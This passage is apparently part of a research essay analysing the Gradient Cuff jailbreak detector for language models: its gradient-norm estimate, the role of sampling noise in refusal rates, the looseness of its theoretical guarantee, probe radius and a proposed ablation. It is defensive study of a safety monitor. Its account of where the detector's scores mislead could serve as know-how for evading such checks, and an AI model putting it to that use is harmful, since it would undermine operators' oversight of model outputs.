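Fine-tuning language models seems to take far fewer queries than the pessimistic theory predicts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 66 billion parameters with MeZO, a zeroth-order method that used one random direction and two evaluations per step. On a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO matched ordinary fine-tuning to within 1%, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps where ordinary fine-tuning took 625, or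 32 times as many. If the number of queries grew in proportion to the number of parameters, that ratio would have been about 13 billion and training would have been hopelessly slow.

MeZO can also optimize scores that have no usable gradient, such as accuracy, which is calculated from yes-or-no outcomes, as a refusal rate is. This worked less well than optimizing a smooth loss. On one question-classification task, accuracy was 68.6% when MeZO optimized accuracy directly and 94.3% when it optimized the smooth loss.

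Malladi and colleagues explain MeZO's speed by the effective rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how a surface curves. The effective rank is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. If a surface has curvatures of 10, 5 and 5 in three directions and none in the others, its effective rank is 20 / 10 = 2, however many dimensions it has. Most of a random step is in useless directions, but moving in directions where the surface doesn't curve does no harm. They prove that if the effective rank near the current point is at most r, the slowdown depends on r instead of the number of dimensions, d.

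The MeZO researchers assumed the low rank rather than measuring it, because measuring it on a large model would take too much computation. Their evidence is indirect. Earlier studies found that trained networks have only a few directions of strong curvature, and that fine-tuning can succeed within fewer than 200 dimensions. MeZO also worked only when the training examples included a suitable text prompt, which the researchers think keeps the new task close to what the model has already learned.

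Even if the refusal loss has a low effective rank, this wouldn't make Gradient Cuff's estimate more accurate. The linear function used above has no curvature, yet the relative squared error of its gradient estimate is still (d + 1) / P. Malladi and colleagues' analysis shows the same inflation, since the squared length of their estimate averages (d + P − 1) / P times that of the true gradient. A low rank makes these errors harmless in optimization, where only a decrease in the loss matters, but not in a detector that measures the estimate's length, because errors in every direction count equally toward that length.

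A gradient estimate would need fewer queries if the gradient lay in a small, known subspace. If an operator knew a 200-dimensional subspace that contained the gradient of the refusal loss for every prompt, 200 forward differences would recover it, apart from noise and curvature. At ten answers per point, that would take 2,010 queries instead of 40,970. Malladi and colleagues cite work showing that even an unknown low-dimensional structure can reduce the number of queries, which then grows in proportion to the structure's dimension and only logarithmically with the full dimension.

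The evidence for such structure, from both MeZO and LOZO, concerns model weights, not refusals as a function of prompt embeddings. LOZO is a later method that builds low-rank structure into its estimates, and it beat MeZO on most datasets in *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024). The closest thing to a test on embeddings is BBT, an older method that tunes a few artificial vectors placed before the prompt. According to Malladi and colleagues, BBT searches only a low-dimensional projection of those vectors because it performs poorly in high dimensions. The projection is therefore a workaround for the search method and doesn't show that the gradient of a refusal loss lies in a small subspace.

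Variance reduction is the other common way to lower the number of queries that zeroth-order methods need. Techniques that reuse information from earlier steps are of little use to a detector, which has no earlier steps. Perpendicular directions work at a single point, but they remove less than 1% of the squared error when P is 10, as calculated above.

### Testing Theorem 1 at the published settings

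Hu and colleagues' own guarantee, Theorem 1, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated gradient is within ε of the true one, where δ is of order 1/N + 1/P and ε is of order 1/√P. They conclude that larger N and P reduce the error. The theorem omits the constants, which contain d and μ, but they appear in the proof, so the guarantee can be calculated for N = 10, P = 10 and μ = 0.02.

The proof adapts the Gaussian bound of Berahas and colleagues, √d Lμ + √d ε_f / μ + r. Since the noise in sampled refusal rates has no fixed limit, Hu and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to find an ε_f that the error in f rarely exceeds. The error exceeds ε_f with probability at most p(1 − p) / (Nε_f²).

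Take a prompt that the model refuses with probability p = 0.3, and allow a 10% chance of failure for the noise and another 10% for the choice of directions. Set L and the true gradient to zero, which makes the bound as small as it can be. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The noise limit is ε_f = √(0.3 × 0.7 / (10 × 0.1)), or 0.458.
2. The noise term is √d ε_f / μ = 64 × 0.458 / 0.02, or about 1,466.
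3. The smallest r that the condition on P allows is √((3 × 4,096 / (10 × 0.1)) × 4 × 0.458² / 0.02²), or about 5,080.
4. The bound on the error is the sum of the two, about 6,550.

When the true gradient is zero, the error is the length of the estimate, so the theorem implies that the score will probably stay below 6,550. This bound is loose, since the score never gets much above 1,012.

However many directions were used, the bound would stay above the maximum score, because the noise term of 1,466 doesn't depend on P. The summary "ε is of order 1/√P" omits this term. Lowering the bound to Vicuna's threshold of 131 with ten directions would take about 24,900 answers from the model at each point, or about 274,000 in all.

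The proof also has a gap. The bound it borrows requires the noise to stay within ε_f at all P + 1 = 11 points where the detector evaluates f, but Hu and colleagues count the chance of failure only once. If the noise at each point independently has a 10% chance of exceeding ε_f, the chance that it stays within ε_f at all 11 points is 31%.

This gap is easy to repair with Hoeffding's inequality, which is sharper than Chebyshev's for averages of yes-or-no outcomes. Raising ε_f to 0.52 then keeps the total chance of a noise failure at 10% across all 11 points, and the bound becomes about 7,400. The missing points therefore matter less than the size of the bound, which was already too large to be useful.

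A bound this loose means the theorem can't explain why the detector would work, but it isn't evidence that the detector fails. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which detection improved with more queries, which they read as support for the theorem. But the experiments measured how many jailbreaks the detector blocked, not how close its estimate came to the true gradient. Detection could improve even if the estimate stayed far from the gradient, as long as the estimate's length distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary prompts more reliably.

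## Does detection need the whole gradient or only its length?

Gradient Cuff compares the length of its estimated gradient with a threshold and ignores the direction. Finding the direction in 4,096 dimensions takes thousands of probes, but ten are enough for a fair estimate of the length, whatever the dimension.

### Length from a few slopes

If φ is linear near the prompt and every evaluation is exact, a Gaussian probe u measures a slope of G × u₁, the gradient's length times the component of u along it. In any dimension, u₁ is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slopes therefore average to zero, but their squares behave differently:

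- The squared slope has a mean of G², because u₁² averages 1.
- Its variance is 2G⁴, because u₁⁴ averages 3, and 3 − 1² = 2.

Averaging the squared slopes over P probes gives an unbiased estimate of G², the squared length of the gradient, with a relative error of √(2/P) that doesn't depend on d. This error is 45% for P = 10 and 10% for P = 200. The relative error in the length is about half as large, or 22% and 5%. With ten probes, the estimated length is within a factor of two of the true length 99% of the time, but the estimated gradient vector has an error about 20 times as long as the gradient.

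Estimating the gradient's squared length, G², is a special case of estimating a matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, from random probes. If each entry of the matrix is the product of two components of the gradient, the trace is G², and probing the matrix with u gives the squared slope along u. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) gives variance formulas for three kinds of probe. For this matrix, P Gaussian probes give a variance of 2G⁴/P, and probes of fixed length √d lower it by less than 0.1%. Probes made of random plus and minus ones have much lower variance if a few components dominate the gradient, and about the same variance otherwise. A rough estimate needs very few probes, since one Gaussian probe gives G to within a factor of ten at least 92% of the time, and three do so at least 99.9% of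 the time.

The survey also covers faster methods, such as Hutch++, but they require multiplying the matrix by a vector. Here that product would be a multiple of the gradient, which the detector doesn't have.

Numerical analysts use the same idea to measure how sensitive a computed answer is to errors in its input. Diao et al. (2016), in *Backward Errors and Small Sample Condition Estimation for ⋆-Sylveter Equations*, credit the method to Kenney and Laub.

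The error of √(2/P) applies to a single prompt with a fresh set of probes. Gradient Cuff seems to reuse the same ten probes for every prompt, so one unlucky set could distort many scores. Epperly and colleagues' version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that 238 probes are enough to estimate the squared lengths of 1,000 gradients all to within 50%, with 90% probability. For a million gradients, the number rises only to 404.

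### What Gradient Cuff's score measures

Instead of averaging squared slopes, Gradient Cuff first builds the vector g(x) and then takes its length. The square of that length is

‖g(x)‖² = (1 / (P²μ²)) × the sum, over all i and j from 1 to P, of DᵢDⱼ × (uᵢ · uⱼ)

Different random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the terms with i = j supply almost all of the sum. The approximate formula for the score can therefore be written as

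score ≈ (√(d/P) / μ) × root-mean-square D

At the published settings, with the 1/P factor included, the score is 1,012 times the root-mean-square D, usually to within about 1%.

Dividing the root-mean-square D by μ gives the length estimate from squared slopes. The score is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gradient's length multiplied by √(d/P), which is about 20. Because this factor is nearly the same for every prompt, it scales the benign scores and the threshold together, and calibration accounts for it. Dividing the published thresholds by this factor gives gradient lengths of about 21.2 for LLaMA-2 and 6.5 for Vicuna.

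The detector could skip the vector and report the root-mean-square D, which would rank prompts almost identically. Its scale also wouldn't change with P, whereas a typical prompt's present score halves when P goes from 10 directions to 40.

The choice of directions still matters. With ten directions and no sampling noise, a prompt whose true gradient is 30% longer than the threshold requires still scores below the threshold about 18% of the time. With 200 directions this almost never happens, but the detector then needs 2,010 queries at ten answers per point.

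This may be why Hu and colleagues improved detection more by adding directions than by adding answers. They started with five answers per point (N = 5) and one direction (P = 1), which takes ten queries, and then raised the budget to 40 queries in two ways, with a false positive target of 10%. Using seven directions raised the average true positive rate by 0.137, while sampling 20 answers per point with one direction raised it by only 0.026. An estimate from one direction has a 20% chance of being less than a quarter of the gradient's true length, however many answers are sampled. With seven directions, the chance is below 0.05%.

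The formula for the score holds whether or not D comes from a slope. A steady slope is unlikely to explain the results for the GCG jailbreaks on LLaMA-2 whose refusal rate apparently went from one extreme to the other in all ten directions. If f starts at 0 or 1, a slope would push it past that limit in about half of all random directions. Since f can't go any further, D would be zero there. The chance that ten random directions all lead away from the limit is 1 in 1,024. These prompts more likely sit at a peak or in a pit of the refusal loss, where the true gradient can be close to zero.

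Gradient Cuff gives high scores to prompts at a peak in the refusal rate, even though the gradient there is close to zero, because it measures how much the refusal rate changes at a certain distance from the prompt. A more accurate gradient estimate could make these prompts harder to detect. For example, central differences would be zero if the peak were symmetric.

### Why the probes have to travel farther

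The distance each probe travels depends on dimension, though the number of directions doesn't. Each of Gradient Cuff's probes travels about 1.28 but typically moves only 0.02 along the gradient. If the gradient's direction were available, a detector could measure the same change with a step of 0.02, 64 times shorter.

Suppose the gradient has length 21.2, the equivalent of LLaMA-2's threshold. If φ is linear over the whole distance, a random step of length 1.28 typically changes the refusal rate by 0.42, while one of length 0.02 changes it by only 0.0066. The second change is 64 times smaller, so the detector would need 64², or 4,096, times as many answers per point to distinguish it equally well from sampling noise.

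Dimension therefore still matters, because a detector must trade probe distance against the number of queries. It can keep N small by probing farther from the prompt, but the score then reflects the gradient at the prompt only if φ stays close to linear over that longer distance. The distance also grows with the size of the model's embeddings. At the same μ, probes would travel a distance of 2.56 in a model with 16,384 numbers per embedding.

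### One shift for all tokens

Gradient Cuff moves every token by the same vector, so even a perfect estimate would give only the length of the sum of the token gradients, and those gradients can cancel each other in the sum. A detector could avoid this by drawing a separate random vector for each token, because the squared slopes would then average to the sum of the gradients' squared lengths.

The next table compares the two for a prompt of 20 tokens. In the first three rows, every token has a gradient of length 1.

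| Token gradients | Length with a shared shift | Length with separate shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All point the same way | 20 | 4.5 |
| All at right angles to each other | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ten pairs of opposites | 0 | 4.5 |
| Only one token matters, with length 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the same shift to every token's embedding gives a much stronger signal than separate shifts when the tokens' gradients point the same way, but no signal when the gradients cancel exactly. A shared shift is reasonable if refusal depends on a general feature that moves all the embeddings the same way. Separate shifts are safer if refusal depends on contrasts between words.

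Separate shifts would take no more queries. They raise the number of dimensions from 4,096 to 81,920 for a 20-token prompt, but the relative error of the squared length is still √(2/P), and each token still moves about 1.28. However, the operator would have to score prompts by the root-mean-square D rather than the length of the estimated vector. That length would include a factor of √(81,920 / 10), or about 91, which would double for a prompt four times as long, so harmless prompts would get high scores just for being long.

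### Estimating the length without bias

With sampled refusals, the average squared slope is no longer an unbiased estimate of G². Errors in D can be positive or negative, but their squares are never negative, so noise raises the estimate. The standard remedy is to multiply two independent estimates of D instead of squaring one. The product is correct on average because the two errors are unrelated.

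Two research groups used the gradient's length in work on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common label. The method also certifies a distance within which no change to the input can alter that label, and knowing the gradient's length can increase this distance.

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) estimate that finding the whole gradient would take 10 billion samples for CIFAR's small images and nearly a trillion for ImageNet's larger ones. Most of their certificates need only lengths, so their main experiments used 200,000 samples for CIFAR and 1.25 million for ImageNet. To estimate a length, they split the samples into two groups, average each group to get a gradient estimate, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The number of samples needed grows with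 √d for ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, but is still proportional to d for the sum of the components' absolute values.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead matches the samples in separate pairs and averages the products. Its guarantee needs a number of samples proportional to d. Even on images of 7 × 7 pixels, the gains were significant only with 10 million samples. The difference comes from how many products each method uses. Two groups of 100 samples form 10,000 cross-pairs. The dot product of the group averages uses all of them, but separate pairing uses only 100.

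Neither method suits a detector with ten directions. The next table shows both methods applied to exact slopes of a linear function with d = 4,096. The figures are calculations, not results from either group.

| Estimate of the squared length | Relative error with 10 directions | Directions for a 45% error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of squared slopes | 45% | 10 |
| Dot product of two group averages | 1,280% | About 310 |
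| Products of separate pairs | 2,860% | About 41,000 |

The products do badly because they combine different directions, which are nearly at right angles. They leave out the i = j terms, which supply almost all of Gradient Cuff's score. The two groups couldn't average squared slopes because each of their samples is a single label at a noisy point. Gradient Cuff can square slopes because it measures a separate difference along each direction.

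Levine and colleagues also avoided the dependence on dimension by not estimating the gradient at all. Their "dipole smoothing" samples two points on opposite sides of the input and records how often both get the same label as the input. It gave modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, particularly with a million samples. A similar check could help a jailbreak detector tell a peak from a slope, since refusals would appear on both sides of a peak.

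A detector can remove the noise bias without reintroducing the dependence on dimension by taking both estimates along the same direction. It splits the ten answers at each point into two batches of five, computes D from each batch, and multiplies the two values. The average of these products over the directions, divided by μ², is an unbiased estimate of the gradient's squared length when φ is linear and the answers are independent.

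Suppose the model never refuses the original prompt and refuses one perturbed copy once in ten answers. D computed from all ten answers is −0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum of squares. If the answers are split into two batches of five, one D is −0.2 and the other is 0, so their product adds nothing. If the model instead refuses the copy six times, three in each batch, both values are −0.6 and their product is 0.36, the same as the square of D from all ten answers. Splitting takes no extra queries, but each batch gives a noisier D than all ten answers would. The average product can also be negative, and the detector should then treat the length as zero.

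## How much of the score is sampling noise?

Suppose the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, and no perturbation changes that. The refusal loss is flat, so its gradient is zero, and a perfect detector would score the prompt zero. Gradient Cuff would typically score it about 207, well above Vicuna's threshold of 131, because it estimates the refusal probability from counts of refusals, which vary from one batch of answers to the next even when the prompt is the same.

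### The noise floor

The size of this effect follows from treating each answer as the toss of a biased coin:

1. A single answer is a refusal with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p).
2. Averaging N independent answers divides the variance by N. The error in f therefore has variance p(1 − p) / N, the expression that Hu and colleagues use in their proof of Theorem 1.
3. D is the difference between two such averages, which come from separate answers. Their variances add, giving 2p(1 − p) / N.
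4. The slope is D / μ, so noise adds 2p(1 − p) / (Nμ²) to the average squared slope.

With p = 0.3 and N = 10, the variance of D is 0.042 and its standard deviation is 0.205. Dividing the standard deviation by μ = 0.02 gives an apparent gradient length of 10.2. The published thresholds correspond to lengths of 6.5 for Vicuna and 21.2 for LLaMA-2. A root-mean-square D of 1 corresponds to a score of 1,012 points, so the noise is 207 points.

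Chen describes the gradient norm as a measure of how the loss landscape changes under random perturbations. But noise raises the norm even when the landscape does not change.

When φ does have a slope, the squared score is the sum of the squared contributions from noise and from real changes, so noise matters most when the real changes are small. Take a prompt with p = 0.3 whose refusal rate really changes by a typical 0.13, which without noise would put its score at Vicuna's threshold. With noise, its score is about 245, and most of the squared score is noise. If the real change is 0.42, enough to reach LLaMA-2's threshold, noise raises the score only from 429 to about 477.

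### Two thresholds, one above the noise

The next table gives the noise score for a flat prompt at several refusal probabilities. The last column is the chance that such a prompt scores above Vicuna's threshold, given that it has passed stage one. All figures are calculated from the published settings, assuming independent answers.

| Refusal probability p | Typical (root-mean-square) noise score | Chance of exceeding 131 |
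|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 136 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 181 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 207 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 226 | 89% |

The typical noise score reaches Vicuna's threshold when the model refuses a prompt about 9% of the time. So on Vicuna, stage two can block a prompt simply because the model sometimes refuses it.

The typical noise score can't exceed 226, about half of LLaMA-2's threshold of 429, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. Even at p = 0.5, a flat prompt that passes stage one exceeds the threshold only about 1% of the time. So if LLaMA-2's detector blocks a prompt at stage two, the prompt's refusal rate almost certainly really changed.

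Inconsistent refusal also can't plausibly explain the strongest jailbreak results on either model, which came from GCG. Three quarters of the GCG jailbreaks that Hu and colleagues measured on Vicuna scored above 557, and half scored above 875. On LLaMA-2, three quarters scored above 862. The probes therefore detect something other than noise in GCG jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues don't give score distributions for the other five attacks, several of which produce fluent text instead of strange character strings, so it's unclear how much of those five attacks' scores on Vicuna is noise.

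Calibration keeps noise from raising the false positive rate on ordinary prompts. If some benign prompts get high scores because Vicuna occasionally refuses them, the operator raises the threshold until only 5% of benign prompts are blocked. A few such prompts may have determined Vicuna's threshold. Calibration doesn't give this protection when users send harmless prompts that the model refuses more often than it refused the calibration set. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* includes a test of this kind. Gradient Cuff, calibrated to block 5% of ordinary benign prompts, blocked 12% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Adding such prompts to the benign data cut this to 8%, but the share of GCG jailbreaks caught fell from 90% to 85%. Noise would produce this pattern, but so would a refusal loss that is truly steep around sensitive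 topics, or more blocking at stage one.

Noise also makes the detector's verdicts less repeatable. *SelfGrader* (2026) compared detectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share of jailbreaks that got past Gradient Cuff varied between runs, at 7.1% ± 4.0 points for manually written jailbreaks and 16.1% ± 6.7 points for a multilingual set. A perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, and GradSafe, which computes gradients exactly, showed no variation. Gradient Cuff's variation could come from new random directions as well as from the sampled answers.

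### One unlucky baseline affects every direction

The noise in the ten values of D is correlated because the detector subtracts the same f(x) each time. If the original prompt draws too few refusals by chance, all ten differences shift together.

For the flat prompt with p = 0.3, the typical score is 147 if the first ten answers contain three refusals, as expected. If they contain one or five, every D is off by 0.2 on average and the typical score is 250, even though the prompt and the model are the same. Adding more directions doesn't help, because each new D has the same baseline error.

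A detector can reduce this problem without more queries by sampling the original prompt more often and the copies less often. Taking 30 answers for the original and 8 for each of the ten copies still uses 110 queries, but it lowers the variance of D by 21% and the noise score at p = 0.3 from 207 to about 185. Stage one would also become more accurate, but each prompt it blocks would take 30 queries instead of ten.

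One benefit of the shared baseline is that it helps catch malicious prompts that pass stage one by chance. A prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time has a 37% chance of passing, because the first ten answers may contain too few refusals. Stage two then draws 100 more answers, most of which are refusals, and the gap between their refusal rate and the unusually low baseline raises the score. On Vicuna, this alone would block about 96% of the flat prompts that passed stage one. Stage two acts here as a second, larger sample of the model's refusals, and would do so even without any perturbation.

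Reusing random numbers could remove much more of the noise. An operator could sample tokens with the same random draws for the original and for each copy. If the perturbation left the token probabilities unchanged, the answers would match word for word and D would be zero. Sharing a random draw between two evaluations has the same benefit in optimization theory. Rounding differences on a busy server would break some of the matches, and a small change early in an answer could change the rest of it. But many refusals begin in the first few words, before the two answers have had much chance to diverge.

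### How consistent are refusals?

The noise floor depends on how often p is well away from 0 and 1. The best direct measurements come from Larsen, whose four models produced 70,080 answers to direct harmful requests. This table shows the flip rate, the share of requests whose verdict varied across the five seeds, at each temperature:

| Temperature | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
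|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 18.4% | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% |

Gradient Cuff uses a temperature of 0.6, and these figures suggest flip rates of roughly 10% to 20% at that temperature. Its top-p setting of 0.9 should make the answers somewhat more consistent, since Larsen did not restrict top-p.

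Five answers are too few to reveal all the inconsistency. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, all five answers will agree in 59% of cases, and the flip rate would not count that request as inconsistent.

The study's three-way verdict also makes the figures too high for this purpose, because a switch between refusal and partial help counts as a flip. Across all 20 answers per request, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped. The average fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

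The judge also adds noise. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku to label the answers and checked whether it gave identical text the same label. Among requests whose five answers at temperature 0 matched exactly, it gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 from Llama and 9 of 154 from Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature therefore came from the judge. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the answers that both labeled. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models in this comparison fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, though that filter may also have removed real variation. Gradient Cuff's keyword search avoids this kind of noise because it always gives the same verdict on the same text, though that verdict can be wrong.

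Inconsistency was concentrated in certain subjects. In the part of the study focused on Llama 3.1 8B, a request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. The model was unstable on 89% of copyright requests, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

These measurements show that refusals are often random, but they don't settle how much of Gradient Cuff's score is noise. Between 78.5% and 92.5% of the four models' answers were refusals, so stage one would block most of these requests before they reached stage two. Larsen also warns that jailbreaks may behave differently. The requests each model complied with most often had the least stable verdicts, so a harmful prompt that gets past stage one may get less consistent verdicts than the average in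 the table.

### Is inconsistency itself a sign of a jailbreak?

A defender of Gradient Cuff can accept all of this and still argue that the noise helps detect unsafe prompts. Hu and colleagues start from the observation that a model sometimes refuses a malicious prompt and sometimes answers it. A model almost never refuses a request for a love poem, so even an occasional refusal is evidence that a prompt is unusual. The noise score is zero when p = 0 and rises steeply as p increases, which makes it well suited to detecting occasional refusals.

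Other detectors use related ideas. SENTRY (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks using the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain its predictions are. *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with the expected safe answers and flags the anomalous ones.

Inconsistency among sampled answers doesn't always reveal unsafe prompts, however. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a negative result from a study that AI agents largely designed, ran and wrote up. The agents sampled several answers to each prompt, grouped them by meaning, and used the spread across groups as a sign of a jailbreak. On Llama and Qwen models, this method missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, mainly because well-aligned models refused them in nearly the same words every time, which made the prompts look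 safe.

Gradient Cuff is protected against that failure because stage one blocks prompts that the model refuses consistently. A jailbreak that works every time is more serious, because the answers to the unaltered prompt contain no refusals and there is no inconsistency to detect. Only a perturbation that brings refusals back can reveal it, so gradient probing can detect such a jailbreak when repeated sampling can't. The near-ceiling GCG scores on LLaMA-2 suggest that perturbations do bring refusals back.

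If occasional refusals are the signal, a simpler detector could send the unaltered prompt 110 times and count the refusals. If it blocked any prompt with nine or more, it would block a prompt with p = 0.05 about 10% of the time, close to the 11% for the noise score on Vicuna. But it would block a prompt with p = 0.1 about 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the noise score. Counting works better because every refusal adds to the total, whereas refusals in the original and in a copy cancel when the detector subtracts them. Counting also needs no access to the embeddings. An operator would have reason to use gradient probing instead only if the perturbations themselves improved detection.

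### Dividing the budget between answers and directions

If the aim is to measure a real slope, noise determines how a detector should divide its queries between answers per point and directions. More answers per point make each D more accurate, while more directions reduce the error from measuring only a small part of the gradient. For a fixed total of B = N × P answers for the copies, we can derive the best compromise if we ignore the shared baseline and assume that φ is linear, that D is roughly normal, and that the detector subtracts the average noise from its squared values.

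Let G be the length of the gradient. The real change along a random direction has variance μ²G², and the noise has variance 2p(1 − p) / N. The variance of D is their sum, V. A squared normal variable has variance 2V², and averaging over P = B / N directions gives an error variance of

(2N / B) × (μ²G² + 2p(1 − p) / N)²

This is smallest when

N = 2p(1 − p) / (μ²G²)

At that point, the noise in D has the same variance as the real change. If D is noisier than that, the detector should sample more answers at each point. If D is less noisy, the answers would be more useful for testing new directions.

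The best N therefore depends on the gradient that the detector is trying to measure. The table applies the formula to gradients that would just reach the published thresholds without noise:

| Refusal probability p | Best N at LLaMA-2's threshold | Best N at Vicuna's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 30 |

Hu and colleagues' ten answers per direction are close to ideal for Vicuna when p = 0.1, but too many for LLaMA-2. At p = 0.3, a LLaMA-2 detector would estimate the squared length with an error of 43% using two answers in each of 50 directions, compared with 55% using ten answers in each of ten directions. For Vicuna, the error is 156% at the published settings and 141% with the best split, so 100 queries are too few to measure a gradient of that size.

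The small values of N in the table apply only to the perturbed copies. The original prompt still needs a larger sample, because a baseline from two answers would be nearly useless and its error would affect every direction. With so few answers per copy, the assumption that D is roughly normal is also poor.

In the published ablation, extra directions improved detection about five times as much as extra answers did. This gives some support to the analysis, which predicts such a difference when the real changes in refusal rate are large. For a gradient at LLaMA-2's threshold with p = 0.3, going from one direction to seven, with five answers per point, reduces the error from 207% to 78%. Going from five answers to 20 in a single direction reduces it only to 158%. For the smaller gradient at Vicuna's threshold, both options give an error of about 320%.

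But more directions would also help a detector that measured only inconsistency. For a perfectly flat prompt with p = 0.3, 20 answers per point and one direction produce two matching refusal counts about 14% of the time, giving a score of exactly zero. With five answers per point and seven directions, all eight counts match only about 0.04% of the time. The ablation can't separate this benefit from that of a better slope estimate.

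### A control with no perturbation

A simple experiment could separate slope from noise. An experimenter would run Gradient Cuff as usual, then again with the same number of queries but with μ set to zero in the probes, so that all 11 batches of answers come from the unaltered prompt. The score formula divides by μ and can't be used when μ is zero, so the second version would score prompts by the root-mean-square D. Multiplying that value by 1,012 would put both versions on the same scale.

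The experimenter would have to calibrate each version's threshold separately so that every version blocks the same share of benign prompts. With the original threshold, the second version would almost certainly catch fewer jailbreaks because its scores are lower. After calibration, the difference between the true positive rates would measure how much the perturbations contribute. A third version could count refusals over all 110 answers to check whether subtracting batches helps.

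The calculations above suggest that on LLaMA-2, the version without perturbations should miss most GCG jailbreaks that work every time, while the full detector catches them. They also suggest that on Vicuna, the version without perturbations might catch many of the jailbreaks that work only some of the time. If it did about as well as the full detector against a given attack, the operator could defend against that attack without changing any embeddings.

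Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Hu and colleagues tested the detector without stage two, but this also removed 100 of the 110 queries, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the perturbations from that of more sampling. Their other ablations vary N and P but keep μ nonzero. *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* and *SelfGrader* later compared Gradient Cuff with other detectors but didn't test its parts separately.

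The nearest equivalent is a study of other defenses. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defenses on open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreaks written in fluent language. It compared each defense with the unprotected model to separate the effect of the defense from that of the model's own safety training. One of them, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. In one case study, the comparison with the unprotected model revealed that these changes made jailbreaks succeed more often, so perturbation can make a model less safe.

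The missing control would be practical to run. With 100 jailbreaks from each of the six attacks and 100 benign prompts, the version without perturbations would take 77,000 answers per model, plus those needed for calibration. Larsen's study generated nearly as many. Recording the refusal counts for every prompt would also show how refusal probabilities are distributed among jailbreaks that pass stage one, which is needed to turn the noise calculations into an estimate for real traffic.

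## What does the smoothing radius decide?

The smoothing radius, about 1.28 at Gradient Cuff's settings, sets how far from the prompt the detector checks for refusals. At a small radius, sampling noise hides real changes in the refusal rate. Increasing the radius makes the changes easier to see, but they may then have little to do with the slope at the prompt.

The score is proportional to D / μ, so the effect of halving μ depends on what produced D:

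| Cause of the change D | D after halving μ | Score after halving μ |
|---|---|---|
| A steady slope | Half as large | Unchanged |
| Gentle curvature around a peak | A quarter as large | Half as large |
| A complete flip at both distances | Unchanged | Twice as large |
| Sampling noise | Unchanged | Twice as large |

Only a steady slope gives a score that doesn't depend on the radius.

### The radius that theory recommends

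For Gaussian directions, the error bound from Berahas and colleagues has a curvature term, √d Lμ, and a noise term, √d ε_f / μ. The derivative of their sum with respect to μ is √d L − √d ε_f / μ², which is zero when

μ = √(ε_f / L)

At this value the two terms are equal.

The formula is hard to use because nobody knows L, the limit on how fast the gradient changes, for a language model's refusal loss. Berahas and colleagues assume that an upper bound on L is available and that ε_f is known, though they note that a few extra evaluations are enough to estimate ε_f. Overestimating either one makes an optimizer that relies on the estimates stall earlier. A detector that overestimated L would probe too close to the prompt and get noisier scores.

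A rough calculation shows how much depends on L. Suppose the refusal loss falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over a distance w along the steepest path. L must then be at least 4 / w². For a prompt with p = 0.3 and ten answers per point, the typical error in f is 0.145. Using that for ε_f gives:

| Distance w over which refusals take over | Smallest possible L | Recommended μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.0019 |
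| 0.1 | 400 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.19 |

Gradient Cuff's μ of 0.02 would therefore be about right if w were 0.1, but no one seems to have published a measurement of w. Hu and colleagues write that their guarantee needs "a proper selection" of μ but give no formula for it, and their ablations vary N and P but not μ.

Even the right L would not determine the best μ, because the bound assumes the worst possible noise. Independent sampling errors don't bias the estimate, but they increase its spread across different sets of directions and answers. Berahas and colleagues bound the spread separately, with one term that grows as μ² and another that shrinks as 1/μ². That bound is smallest when μ is about 2√(ε_f / L) / √d, which for d = 4,096 is 1/32 of the first recommendation. For w = 0.1, the first recommendation is 0.019 and this one is 0.0006. Both come from worst-case bounds, so an operator would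 do better to try several radii on real prompts.

### Probes as long as the embeddings

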